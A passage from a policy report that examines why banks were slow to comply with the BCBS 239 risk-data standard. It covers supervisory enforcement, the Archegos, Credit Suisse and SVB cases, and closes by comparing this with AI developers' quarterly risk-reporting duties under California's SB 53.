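Fading memories of the crisis may explain some of the delay, but they don't seem to be the main cause. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision feared in 2013 that banks would slacken as those memories faded. If that were the main reason, banks should have progressed fastest at the start. Instead, nearly half of the banks in the 2015 survey expected to miss the deadline, and progress was marginal in 2017 and clearer in 2018.

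The low priority of spending with no immediate return explains the slow start better, and it also explains why banks acted when a new shock exposed the problems caused by poor data. The Basel Committee reported in 2023 that banks had taken or planned action on their data after the pandemic and other recent shocks. Some began to collect individual transactions from their subsidiaries' systems instead of ready-made totals, so that head office could sort the data in new ways. Banks could have started such projects before the shocks.

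The benefits are also harder to measure than the costs, because a bank can't easily count the losses it avoids by getting a risk report a week earlier. Managers who want money for the work therefore tend to point to other gains. The bank with too many data lakes won support from its local businesses by focusing on how they would use the data. In its 2026 newsletter, the Basel Committee suggested that banks could get funding for tracing data by showing that the work cuts costs and improves efficiency.

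These arguments help get a project approved, but they can change its aim. A system that a bank buys mainly to cut costs will produce the usual monthly reports more cheaply. It may still be too rigid to answer an unexpected question in a crisis, because that ability costs extra and saves nothing in a normal month. Consistent with this, the Committee found that banks improved their data dictionaries and central data stores, while some continued to struggle with sudden requests.

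### A standard with open wording and a growing scope

Banks struggled early on with the freedom that BCBS 239 leaves them. According to Digital Finance Analytics, the main difficulties in supervisors' first assessment were technical problems and deciding where to set the threshold for a material error or omission.

Wording that is open to interpretation can delay a bank. The bank may spend a long time working out what its supervisor wants, or it may choose a narrow reading, finish early and then learn that the supervisor reads the rules more broadly. The Basel Committee acknowledged in 2020 that some supervisors had refined their expectations as they gained experience, and that this might be one reason for banks' later completion dates.

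Those supervisors had some reason to change their minds. The Committee did not want every bank to adopt the same system, and supervisors who had just watched banks struggle in a crisis had learned something about what a good system must do. Still, a bank planning its work in 2014 could not have known what its supervisor would expect in 2022.

Unclear wording in the standard probably isn't the main cause of the delay. Most of the failures that supervisors describe, such as being unable to trace figures to their source or needing weeks of manual work to total exposures, would count as failures on any reading of the standard. The ECB was still finding the same weaknesses two and a half years after its 2024 guide gave euro-area banks a clearer idea of what counts as a late report, though that is a short time in which to replace a bank's systems.

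The scope of the work has also grown. By 2020, many banks had expanded their BCBS 239 programmes beyond risk data to include financial reporting, reports to regulators and the plans for rescuing or winding up a failing bank. By 2023, many had also added more subsidiaries and new kinds of risk. Each addition delays completion, though it may make sense because these reports draw on the same records and a bank would waste money by cleaning them several times.

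The Committee contributed to this growth. In a 2023 report, it listed wider programmes as a cause of longer timetables but also recommended that banks apply the standard more broadly and that supervisors encourage this. A bank that followed this advice could improve steadily and still appear behind schedule.

Banks also have to reassess their risk data whenever they buy another firm, move data to an outside computing supplier or launch a new product. For this reason the Committee came to describe compliance as a continuing effort, although the January 2016 deadline had made it look like a project that a bank could finish. A bank that disbanded its project team once the supervisor was satisfied could fall behind again within a few years.

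### Banks that judged themselves compliant

Supervisors told the Basel Committee that banks tended to rate their own compliance more favourably than the supervisors did. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant, in certain cases since several assessments earlier, while still running multi-year programmes to fix serious data problems. Most of these banks explained that they read the Principles narrowly and saw these problems as outside the standard.

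Banks had also graded themselves too favourably when supervisors questioned them in 2009.

Banks' forecasts were also too optimistic. In the 2015 survey, 17 of the 31 banks did not say they would miss the deadline, but two years later supervisors found that only one bank had met it. Part of the gap arises because banks made the forecasts and supervisors judged the results. The two groups of banks also differed slightly, but not enough to explain the difference between 17 and one.

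The next set of forecasts also proved wrong. In the assessment of the position at the end of 2018, the expected dates of full compliance were as follows, according to the Basel Committee:

| Expected date of full compliance | Banks |
|---|---|
| By 2019 | 10 |
| By 2020 | 13 |
| By 2021 | 6 |
| After 2021 | 5 |

If these dates had held, 29 of the 34 banks would have complied by the end of 2021, but in June 2022 two of 31 had. Some of the 29 may have meant only a rating of 3 on some Principles, because the Committee also described most banks as expecting to apply the Principles "fully or in large part" by the end of 2020. Most banks did reach a 3 or a 4.

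An optimistic self-assessment can cause delays as well as hide them. If managers tell the board that the bank complies, directors have little reason to approve more spending, and the project may lose its staff. The Committee did not measure how often this happened, but it reported in 2020 that some banks had set up independent units to check their risk data, and that these units had told boards and senior managers about material weaknesses. A bank with such a unit may rate itself lower than a bank without one, even if its data are better.

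Supervisors' ratings also have limits. Each national authority rates its own banks, and some look more closely than others, so if a British and a Japanese bank both have a 3, outsiders can't be sure that they comply equally well. Three banks with the top rating of 4 for 2017 no longer had it a year later. Still, when a bank and its supervisor disagree, the supervisor's rating deserves more weight, because the supervisor can compare the bank with others and has less to gain from a good result.

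### The case for the banks

The banks say compliance took so long because the work was large, expensive and complicated, not because they neglected it. The Basel Committee included much of this argument in its 2026 summary of meetings with the industry. To trace a figure, a bank must follow it through old and scattered systems, and the path changes whenever somebody changes one of those systems. Suitable software is hard to find, and the tracing requires many staff. A bank with subsidiaries in several countries must also satisfy supervisors with different expectations.

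The Committee used to give much the same explanation. In 2018, it attributed the delay mainly to complex IT projects that depended on one another. By 2023, it attributed the delay largely to banks not making the work a priority and boards not taking responsibility for it, as well as to the difficulty of improving systems. It added that banks' global operations, their changing business and the demand for more detailed and frequent data might have contributed.

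Complexity is a good explanation for missing the first deadline, because a bank with thousands of systems could hardly have rebuilt them in the three years between the publication of BCBS 239 and January 2016. It is a weaker explanation for why several banks still lacked common data definitions in June 2022, more than nine years after publication. Writing those definitions mostly requires departments to agree with each other, which takes a decision from the bank's leadership more than new technology. Complexity better explains delays in applying the definitions to every old system, which is much harder.

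Banks also chose some of their complexity by buying other firms and putting off merging their systems, which saved money in the meantime. Supervisors rarely penalised the delay, which made it cheaper. When a bank's managers call the cost of repair unexpectedly high, part of that cost comes from those earlier decisions.

Whether complexity or neglect did more to delay banks matters for AI developers. If old computer systems were the main obstacle, developers could expect to set up fast risk reporting more easily than banks did, because most are young companies that have not spent decades buying competitors and inheriting their systems. If the main obstacle was managers putting off work with no immediate return, a developer racing its competitors would face the same temptation.

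The Committee did not name the two banks it found fully compliant in its 2022 assessment, which makes it harder to judge whether complexity explains the delay. The 31 banks assessed ranged from State Street, which mainly looks after other investors' assets, to HSBC, which lends and trades around the world. Complexity would be a poor excuse for the other 29 if the two compliant banks were among the most complicated in the group, but the banks' defence would look much stronger if those two were among the simplest.

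## What have supervisors done about banks that lag?

National supervisors have relied mainly on letters. The Basel Committee compared the measures that supervisors could take against the 31 banks with those they had taken, as part of its 2022 assessment. Supervisors commonly sent follow-up letters about the faults they had found, or ordered banks to commission independent reviews. They very rarely took measures that would cost a bank much money, such as imposing a capital add-on, limiting its business or restricting its dividends, even though several banks had made little progress.

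Supervisors' letters to banks are private. According to the Committee, supervisors also seldom publish reports on compliance or discuss it with several banks together, partly because each bank's position is confidential. Investors and competitors therefore don't find out that a particular bank has fallen behind, and can't press it to improve. In countries that never made the Principles binding, a supervisor also has no specific rule to enforce. It has to use its general powers to argue that poor data make the bank unsafe, which is hard to prove while the bank is profitable.

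A capital add-on puts steadier pressure on a bank. Suppose a bank has €400 billion of risk-weighted assets (its assets, scaled by how risky they are) and its supervisor adds 0.25 percentage points to its capital requirement. The bank must hold another €1 billion of capital. If shareholders expect a return six percentage points higher than lenders do, this costs the bank about €60 million a year until the supervisor removes the add-on. The pressure would be weaker on a bank with plenty of spare capital.

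In 2023 the Basel Committee recommended that supervisors consider capital add-ons, business restrictions and fines when banks were too slow to fix serious faults that had lasted for years.

### The ECB's change of approach

The ECB had begun to change its approach a year earlier, in 2022, when it started a three-year round of inspections devoted to risk data. According to the ECB newsletter article *Sound risk data reporting* (2025), inspectors followed the same centrally coordinated procedure at every bank they visited, about a third of the banks the ECB supervises directly. The ECB then used what the inspectors had learned to write the 2024 Guide, which gave supervisors a common benchmark for judging banks in different countries.

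During 2024 the ECB also reviewed a sample of banks with different kinds of business. Many had not recently compared their practices with BCBS 239, and banks repeatedly failed to give a credible date for finishing the work. Because a supervisor can't penalise a bank for missing a deadline that was never set, the ECB adopted an escalation process in which it gives each bank a timetable with interim milestones and uses stronger powers if the bank falls behind.

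The ECB also made directors accountable for the data. Since 2023, the management body of each large bank has had to sign an annual report on data governance and data quality. The ECB fills in indicators of the quality of the bank's figures beforehand, and the bank answers a questionnaire. In the 2024 exercise, 105 banks took part. Directors knew more about the subject than in the previous year's pilot, but the banks' answers showed they did not yet consider themselves fully in line with the ECB's expectations.

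These answers were more modest than the self-assessments of some global banks. The comparison is loose because the two groups of banks differ, but directors may also be more careful with a form that they have to sign and that the ECB uses when it scores the bank.

The ECB's indicators are less useful for judging speed. One measures how accurate, complete and punctual a bank's submissions to its supervisors are, and another tracks how much the bank later revises them. Neither measures how long a risk report takes to reach the bank's own board. A bank that leaves an error uncorrected could even score better on the revisions indicator than one that fixes it.

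### Payments that grow each day

Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said in an interview that supervisors first talk to the bank, then send letters without legal force, and then issue formal, binding ones. If the bank still doesn't comply, the ECB can impose periodic penalty payments. These accrue daily after the deadline until the bank complies, for at most six months, according to *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day.

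The ECB can also impose a one-off penalty for a breach of EU law. The penalty can reach 10% of a bank's annual turnover, or twice the profit it made or the loss it avoided through the breach, according to Mondaq's *ECB Sanctions For Failure To Comply With Climate Stress Tests*. It punishes a breach that has already happened, unlike periodic payments, which are meant to end a continuing one.

The ECB disclosed its first periodic penalty in November 2025, against the Spanish bank ABANCA. The second, announced in February 2026, was €7,551,050 against the French bank Crédit Agricole, according to *7,5 mln euro za opóźnienie* in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna. Both banks were penalized for failing to assess properly and on time how much climate and environmental risks mattered to them, not for failures in risk data aggregation.

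Crédit Agricole received a binding decision on 8 February 2024 that gave it until 31 May to comply, and it was in breach for 75 days. The ECB based the penalty on the seriousness and length of the breach and the bank's daily turnover. It came to about €100,700 a day, or €7.6 million in total, which was roughly 0.1% of the bank's 2024 profit of €7.1 billion. If the 75 days ran without a break from the deadline, the bank had complied by mid-August 2024, some eighteen months before the ECB announced the penalty. In that case, any effect on the bank's behaviour must have come from the threat of a payment.

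Bloomberg asked whether the ECB would now use such payments for risk data. Elderson (2026), in *Interview with Bloomberg*, replied on 19 February that they were "currently neither imminent nor excluded". He said too many banks had been slow, but the ECB was still working through the earlier steps. Nine months later, according to Becker, the ECB still said enforcement would follow if banks left serious faults unrepaired. Becker mentioned no penalty payment for risk data.

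The climate cases are the best available evidence on whether the process works. Elderson said that the ECB had issued 32 binding decisions, including a first wave of 22 about the assessment that ABANCA and Crédit Agricole failed to complete on time. The other 20 banks in that wave completed it within the extra time they got, so a binding decision with a threat of daily payments seems to have been enough for most of the 22.

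But a bank can finish a climate assessment in a few months by assigning more people to it. Rebuilding its data systems can take years, and six months of daily payments would end long before the work was complete. To use the same threat for risk data, the ECB would have to split the repair into smaller tasks with their own deadlines, such as agreeing on a data dictionary or tracing the sources of ten key figures. It could use the milestones in its escalation process for this.

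The process is also slow. The ECB published its climate expectations in 2020 and imposed its first climate penalty five years later. At the same pace, the first penalty for risk data would come in 2029, five years after the 2024 Guide. The ECB has less reason to be patient with risk data, because the largest banks have had BCBS 239 since 2013, whereas climate risk was new to banks in 2020.

### Fines for wrong figures

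The ECB has been quicker to punish banks that send it wrong figures. In February 2026 it fined JPMorgan's European arm €12.18 million, more than Crédit Agricole's penalty, for misreporting its capital figures. The fine had nothing to do with how quickly the bank's own managers received risk reports.

A smaller case a month later was closer to the subject of BCBS 239. EU rules bar a bank from having an exposure to any one party worth more than 25% of its capital. Nordea Finance Finland broke these rules for 13 consecutive quarters because it counted guaranteed debts as exposures to the debtors instead of the guarantors, which EU law had stopped allowing in 2021. The ECB fined it €2.26 million and found serious negligence, according to Debrecen Sun's *ECB Fines Nordea Finland for Breaching Large Exposure Limits* (2026).

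Suppose a lender with €100 million of capital holds €2 million of debt from each of 20 customers, and the same insurer guarantees all of it. The lender's largest exposure is 2% of its capital if it counts by customer, but €40 million, or 40%, if it counts by guarantor, which is well over the limit. Principle 4, on completeness, is meant to catch this kind of concentration.

The ECB could fine Nordea Finance Finland because the law set a precise limit and the ECB could identify the quarters in which the company had broken the rules. Slow internal reporting is harder to punish because the ECB's 20-working-day limit is an expectation in a Guide that has no legal force. A bank that takes 40 days has therefore not broken a numerical rule.

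The ECB can turn an expectation into a binding decision for one bank, but the bank can then ask for an internal review or go to the EU's Court of Justice. Jones Day noted that such challenges are hard to win in court and particularly complex when the decision is based on non-binding guidance. A supervisor would still need to show in detail why a late report makes that particular bank unsafe.

### Citigroup

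American regulators went much further with Citigroup, without relying on BCBS 239. On 7 October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, fined Citigroup's main subsidiary, Citibank, $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC treated these failures as unsafe banking practices under American law. The same day, the Federal Reserve issued an order, without a fine, requiring the parent company to fix its risk management and controls, including the quality of its data.

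The OCC also ordered Citibank to get its approval before any significant acquisition, and reserved the right to restrict the business further or demand changes among senior managers and directors. This is close to what Principle 13 of BCBS 239 suggests for a bank that fails to fix its data. The acquisition limit probably had little effect on Citigroup, because in 2021 it began selling many of its consumer banks abroad.

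On 10 July 2024, both regulators fined the bank for moving too slowly. The Federal Reserve fined Citigroup $60.6 million for violating the 2020 order. It found too little progress on data quality and inadequate controls to manage the risk in the meantime. The OCC fined Citibank another $75 million and amended its order, requiring the bank to check every quarter that it was giving the work enough money and staff. The new fines totaled $135.6 million, about four days of Citigroup's 2024 profit of $12.7 billion.

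The OCC withdrew that amendment in December 2025, but both regulators' 2020 orders were still in force after more than five years. The withdrawal may mean that Citigroup had shown it was spending enough on the repairs. But the OCC had also changed leadership in 2025, under an administration that favoured lighter supervision, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the bank's data had improved.

### Did tougher measures speed up the repairs?

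The Citigroup case shows that a large fine and a binding order don't guarantee a quick repair, but it can't show whether the bank would have been slower without them. Regulators also tend to punish the banks with the worst problems, so a punished bank may take longer than others even if the punishment helps.

A better test would compare similar banks under strict and lenient supervisors. The Basel Committee's ratings don't allow this comparison, because supervisors rarely used severe measures and a strict supervisor may also give lower ratings. The ECB's inspections have the same problem, so the persistent weaknesses it described in 2026 could partly reflect better detection.

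Small or unlikely penalties might not change much because a bank can save more by delaying than it expects to pay. Suppose a bank of Crédit Agricole's size postpones a €300 million data project by a year. If money costs it 6% a year, it saves €18 million. A periodic penalty at Crédit Agricole's daily rate would cost about €18.3 million over the full six months, so a bank certain to face it would gain nothing by waiting. But if its managers think the chance is one in ten, the expected cost of the penalty is only about €1.8 million, far less than the bank saves by waiting.

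The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping staff on manual work for another year and the embarrassment of a public penalty, which may matter more to directors than the money. It also assumes that the ECB would impose only one payment. Under these assumptions, making a penalty more certain would do about as much as making it larger. The ECB's plan to set deadlines for every bank and follow up on them could therefore matter more than any single fine.

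### The case against tougher measures

Banks can be slow even when they have a reason to hurry. The ECB acknowledges that repairing risk data is often costly, takes time and carries significant risk. A bank that replaces its loan system too quickly may lose records or interrupt its business. A bank facing daily penalty payments may also choose the fastest way to meet its supervisor's deadline, such as hiring people to assemble the required report by hand, a kind of process that breaks down in a crisis.

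Supervisors can also ask for too much at once. *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026) reports that large euro-area banks had about 12,000 outstanding supervisory measures of all kinds by the end of 2025, or around 100 each. In his Bloomberg interview, Elderson conceded that banks had a point in complaining that they couldn't tell which findings to fix first.

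Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar argument in October 2026, citing the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. By her account, none of the 54 supervisory findings the bank had received since 2019 concerned the interest-rate and liquidity risks that destroyed it. Supervisors had known of those risks at least nine months before the failure, but it was unclear who had the authority to act on them, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. The Federal Reserve's own 2023 review did list findings on how the bank planned and tested its liquidity, so her claim depends on which risks one regards as core. Her point about authority holds either way, because more findings would not have settled who should act.

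The ECB has responded to such criticism by doing less about minor faults. Since 2025, banks have been able to close low-severity findings themselves, without sending documents to the ECB. In October 2026, the ECB was due to begin reviewing all its open measures to drop or simplify those that matter little. In June 2026, Elderson (2026) said in *Fireside chat* that the ECB was also reviewing nearly a hundred publications containing supervisory expectations and good practices, and would retire a significant number. He did not say whether the 2024 Guide was among them.

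The ECB is issuing far fewer new measures. It issued about 30% fewer in its 2025 review than the year before, according to Reporter.gr's *ΕΚΤ*, a Greek news report, and Becker put the fall in 2026 at about 50%. Together, the two cuts leave roughly a third of the 2024 number. The share concerning internal governance, the category under which the ECB assesses risk data, rose from 17% to 24% between 2025 and 2026, but the number of governance measures still fell by about 30% because the total halved.

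This need not weaken the ECB's work on risk data. Narring and colleagues expect supervisors to use stronger tools on the serious faults that remain. The ECB also titled a speech on 6 October 2026 *Effective supervision through timely remediation*.

Serious data problems often consist of many small ones. An undocumented spreadsheet at one subsidiary and a missing customer code at another may each deserve a low severity rating. But if a bank has fifty such faults, its staff may need weeks to calculate an exposure that the board wants by the evening. A supervisor who lets the bank close each finding separately should still run a fire drill to test how long the whole calculation takes.

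## Did better risk data help banks in later crises?

The Basel Committee and the ECB both cite the crises since 2020 as reasons for banks to improve their risk data. They could be making any of three claims. The crises provide some evidence that a bank needs timely data to get through a crisis, but a clear case against the claim that timely data will protect it. They provide little that could settle whether BCBS 239 gave banks better data than they would otherwise have had.

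### Covid-19 and the sanctions on Russia

During the pandemic, many borrowers could suspend loan repayments. Borrowers on these payment holidays had no payments to miss, so banks lost one of the usual signs that a loan is going bad. To estimate its losses, a bank had to know how much it had lent to the worst-hit industries and when each payment holiday would end.

According to the ECB, banks with strong data systems were able to refine the indicators in their risk appetite frameworks, reset their limits for the most affected sectors and build dashboards to track the end of the payment holidays. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, banks with business in the region had to reassess their exposure to Russia under new sanctions, particularly at their subsidiaries there, and report on it more often. This resembled the Basel Committee's 2013 example of a sudden request for credit exposures to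 a list of countries.

Other banks managed less well. The Basel Committee reported that frequent requests for tailored figures strained banks' systems, and that some banks had to redesign or simplify internal processes to cope. Some compiled the figures by hand. Practice seems to have helped, because some banks said regular fire drills had taught them how to balance speed against accuracy and completeness.

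Neither body gave figures for how much the better systems helped. A useful figure would be how much banks with a pandemic dashboard lost on loans to hotels, compared with banks without one. Governments supported many borrowers in 2020, so even a bank with poor data could have had small losses. Well-managed banks probably have both better data and safer loans, so it is hard to attribute smaller losses to the data alone.

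In the ECB's most concrete example, a bank closed out a portfolio during market turmoil without substantial losses. The ECB presented this as a benefit of strong data aggregation, but it attributed the result to early stress tests and a conservative approach to margin, the collateral that a client deposits to cover possible losses. A bank can use good data to work out how much margin it needs, but its managers still have to demand it from the client.

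### Archegos: warnings that managers already had

Credit Suisse's managers failed to do so with Archegos Capital Management, a private firm that invested Bill Hwang's wealth. Archegos bet on share prices through swaps with several banks. In these swaps, the bank pays the client when the shares rise, and the client pays the bank when they fall. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, but it loses money if the client cannot pay and the shares have fallen by more than the client's margin. In the week of 22 March 2021, some of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply and it ran out of cash. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

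The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Its findings, in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), draw on more than 80 interviews and a collection of over 10 million documents and other data. The investigators found that Archegos had exceeded two kinds of limit for months. One capped potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted, excluding the most unlikely outcomes. The other capped the bank's loss in a hypothetical market fall.

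| Date | Measure | Exposure to Archegos | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | More than $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July 2020 | Loss in a market fall | More than $600 million | $250 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Loss in a market fall | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Loss in a milder market fall | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

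The last row uses a milder scenario because the bank's business side had argued for one and the risk department agreed. Archegos still exceeded the limit. In February 2021, a month after downgrading Archegos's credit rating, the bank raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million, and Archegos exceeded those too.

The bank had also made itself more vulnerable in 2019, when it cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. It calculated the margin when a swap began and then kept the dollar amount fixed. If $100 million of shares doubled in value, the original $7.5 million margin would cover only 3.75% of the position.

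A committee of senior executives, created after another fund's default cost the bank $214 million, discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for reducing the risk. On 8 March 2021 it discussed Archegos again and decided to ask for $250 million of extra margin if talks on a new margin system stalled. Staff had already calculated that the rules for Archegos's other account at the bank would require about $3 billion. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid out $2.4 billion of excess margin that Archegos had asked for. It was obliged to pay, but it could also have called for more margin on three days' notice and never did.

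If Archegos had posted the $3 billion and kept the same positions, the loss would have been closer to $2.5 billion. Archegos might have refused and taken its business elsewhere, but then another bank would have borne the loss. The investigators declined to estimate how much money the bank would have saved by acting earlier.

### How much was a data failure?

Credit Suisse's risk committees worked with figures four to six weeks old. A meeting on 7 January 2021, for example, used figures from the end of November. Credit-risk staff got verified figures on the hypothetical losses only once a month, and rough ones twice a week. They could not see Archegos's individual positions in their own systems and had to ask the business side to run any special scenario.

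But Archegos exceeded its limit for hypothetical losses almost every week from July 2020 until it defaulted. A report six weeks old would have shown the breach by early September, more than six months before the default. Senior managers on the business side had received weekly risk reports on Archegos since November 2019. The old figures did keep the risk committees from seeing how fast the danger was growing. Archegos's holdings at the bank rose from $9.5 billion in September 2020 to about $21 billion in early March 2021.

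Unreliable figures probably did more harm than late ones. In January 2020 the bank changed how it calculated potential exposure, and the results became so volatile that staff stopped trusting them. When a client's figure jumped, staff spent a long time checking the model instead of dealing with the client. Their distrust was partly justified, because the model put potential exposure to Archegos near zero three weeks before the default. Even the model's August 2020 figure, at 26 times the limit, was only about a tenth of the eventual loss.

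The hypothetical losses were also too low because the standard scenarios assumed that the whole market fell together. Archegos had bet on a few companies and partly offset this with bets against broad share indices, so its portfolio looked safer in those scenarios than it was. Aggregating the data faster would not have corrected this error.

Credit Suisse also lacked information that no internal system could supply. Archegos told its banks only on 25 March that its positions across all of them totalled $120 billion, and the investigators thought it had probably deceived Credit Suisse about the size of those positions. But Archegos had told the bank's credit staff that its holdings elsewhere were similar, and in February an analyst warned that Archegos might be forced to sell if the other banks raised their margins too. Nobody raised this at the March committee meeting.

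Senior employees told the investigators they received so many reports that they struggled to digest them. Archegos appeared in the board's papers only once, in December 2020, on page 47 of the appendices to a risk report. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March 2021, the day before it defaulted.

The investigators concluded that the data, despite any weaknesses, were "unquestionably sufficient" to alert staff. The dates and figures support this conclusion, so Archegos was mainly a failure to act on known data, which bad models and stale reports made easier to excuse. Credit Suisse acknowledged the findings in its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021).

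The investigation found no evidence that anyone had taken the problem to the board, but the bank's own directors commissioned it, which is one reason for caution. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, pointed out that American rules required the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review quarterly reports on its exposures, and said the investigators did not address this duty. Another warning may therefore have reached someone senior, though it is not known who handled those reports.

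After the default, Credit Suisse introduced daily reports on the exposures of the business that had dealt with Archegos. It also began work on a rule that would send a large breach of a potential-exposure limit to the executive board if staff hadn't fixed it within five days, and then to the board's risk committee. The rule addresses what went wrong more directly than the reports do, because it forces someone senior to respond to a breach.

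### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Two years later, Credit Suisse's customers and business partners lost confidence in it. In *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, wrote that the causes included a strategy the bank never carried out consistently, repeated scandals, heavy losses, and bonuses that stayed high even in bad years. Clients withdrew a net CHF 111 billion of assets in the last quarter of 2022, and deposit withdrawals sped up within days in March 2023.

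| Day in March 2023 | Deposit outflow (CHF billion) | Previous day's outflow (CHF billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Wednesday 15 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Thursday 16 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Friday 17 | 10.1 | 17.1 |

A manager who used Tuesday's figure to predict Wednesday's withdrawals would have underestimated them by a factor of five. That Wednesday, FINMA and the Swiss National Bank announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. FINMA based this statement on the figures available that day, and the statement may have been accurate. By midday on Friday, the bank would have been insolvent without another CHF 20 billion from the central bank.

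Rapid figures were useful once the run had begun. On the morning of Sunday 19 March, Credit Suisse's treasury department estimated that the bank needed about CHF 100 billion to start the week safely. The estimate covered three days of possible withdrawals, advance payments to other banks and the cash that foreign regulators expected the bank to hold. That evening UBS agreed to take Credit Suisse over, and on Monday Credit Suisse received exactly that amount in further emergency loans. FINMA has since said it will pay more attention to whether banks can forecast their cash accurately and on time. Such forecasts help a central bank decide how much to lend, but they don't stop customers from withdrawing their money.

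The ECB draws a stronger lesson about data, writing that a Swiss supervisory report suggests weak data aggregation often leaves managers without timely and accurate information. FINMA found serious risk-management deficiencies in almost all of Credit Suisse's problem areas, but it did not list slow data among the main reasons for the bank's failure. It had also told the bank about many of its faults, carrying out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and recording 382 points for the bank to act on, 113 of them high-risk or critical. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry likewise blamed the bank's directors and managers, who had been reluctant to accept FINMA's interventions, according to Swissinfo's *Parliamentary inquiry on Credit Suisse collapse blames mismanagement*.

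### Silicon Valley Bank and the speed of a run

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, was not a G-SIB, so the 2016 deadline did not apply to it. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion of capital. It failed to raise the money, and California's bank regulator closed it two days later.

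Any monthly report would have come too late. Under the ECB's limit of 20 working days, directors would have received the end-of-February figures more than two weeks after the bank closed. Even with a daily report ready the next day, they would have seen Thursday's withdrawals on Friday. Only figures a few hours old would have been useful, and mainly for working out how much cash the bank needed.

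The weaknesses behind the run had built up much more slowly. The bank was exposed to rising interest rates, which lower the value of existing bonds because new ones pay more, and it relied heavily on deposits too large for government insurance to cover fully. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement by leaders who did not manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risk. Its review covers 2017 to 8 March 2023 and leaves out the closure, so this judgment is about the years when the bank took on the risk. A monthly report would have been fast enough in those years. The Federal Reserve also blamed its own supervisors for not doing enough about the weaknesses they had found.

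How quickly a bank can react to a change depends on both the age of its reports and the time it needs to act on them. Credit Suisse could demand more margin from Archegos on three days' notice. With a daily report up to two working days old, it might have taken five days to react. Archegos's positions began to lose value on a Monday, and by Thursday it could not pay. The bank had to act before the fall, when the limit breaches were its main warning. Silicon Valley Bank would have needed even longer to replace its bonds or find new investors.

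### Did BCBS 239 make the difference?

Banks did not need full compliance to survive. Of the 31 banks in the Basel Committee's 2022 assessment, only Credit Suisse failed in 2023, so at least 28 of the 29 that fell short of full compliance survived. Survival is a crude test, however, because a bank can survive large losses that better data would have reduced. The case for timely data is strongest where a risk is spread across many departments, as with exposure to Russia, because no single manager can see the total. Archegos, by contrast, dealt mainly with one business at Credit Suisse, where staff already knew it was far over its limits.

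It is even harder to say whether the standard itself improved banks' data. Supervisors' ratings of banks rose overall between 2017 and 2022, and BCBS 239 gave supervisors a common basis for demanding fixes. But banks had other reasons to invest. One bank in the Basel Committee's case studies rebuilt its reporting because of new capital rules, wider disclosure requirements and its own executives' demand for analysis. Others acted only after a crisis had exposed their weaknesses. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much each of these causes contributed to the rise in ratings.

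A researcher could compare the losses, capital and lending of banks just large enough to be named G-SIBs with those of banks just below the threshold, before and after the deadline. But extra capital requirements for G-SIBs began to take effect at the same time, so if those banks later lost less or lent more cautiously, the capital rules might be the reason. Some countries also applied the standard to smaller banks, which would blur the comparison.

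Archegos is a smaller test, because six of the banks that dealt with it were in the 2022 assessment. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. Without the banks' individual ratings, outsiders can't check whether those with better data lost less. Even if they did, the reason could be margins rather than data, because Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its other banks required higher margins and adjusted them as its positions changed.

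## How often must AI developers report risk today?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to report risk every three months, though all three let a developer propose another schedule. This is the shortest regular reporting interval in the American state laws and EU rules signed by December 2026. The EU's code of practice asks for an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. Developers must also report on risk when they release a model, and report serious incidents by deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. These rules barely address how quickly risk information must reach a company's own directors, which is the main subject of BCBS 239.

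### Three-monthly summaries in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition and size thresholds.

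A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Internal use includes, for example, letting a model write the company's own software, which can begin long before customers get access to the model. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". A company that prefers to report every six months only has to tell the office in writing. To object, the state would have to argue that six months was unreasonable. Banks also choose their reporting frequency under BCBS 239, but their supervisors are supposed to review the choice.

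The phrase "any assessment" weakens the duty further, because the law doesn't state how often a developer must assess its models. The developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use. If that framework calls for one assessment a year, three of the year's four summaries may contain nothing new.

The law also sets no limit on how old an assessment may be when the summary arrives. A developer could comply by testing its internal model at the start of each quarter, on 2 January and 1 April 2027, and sending the summaries on 31 March and 30 June. Just before the second summary arrived, the state's newest information would be 179 days old. Testing on the last day of each quarter would also comply, and would cut this to 91 days.

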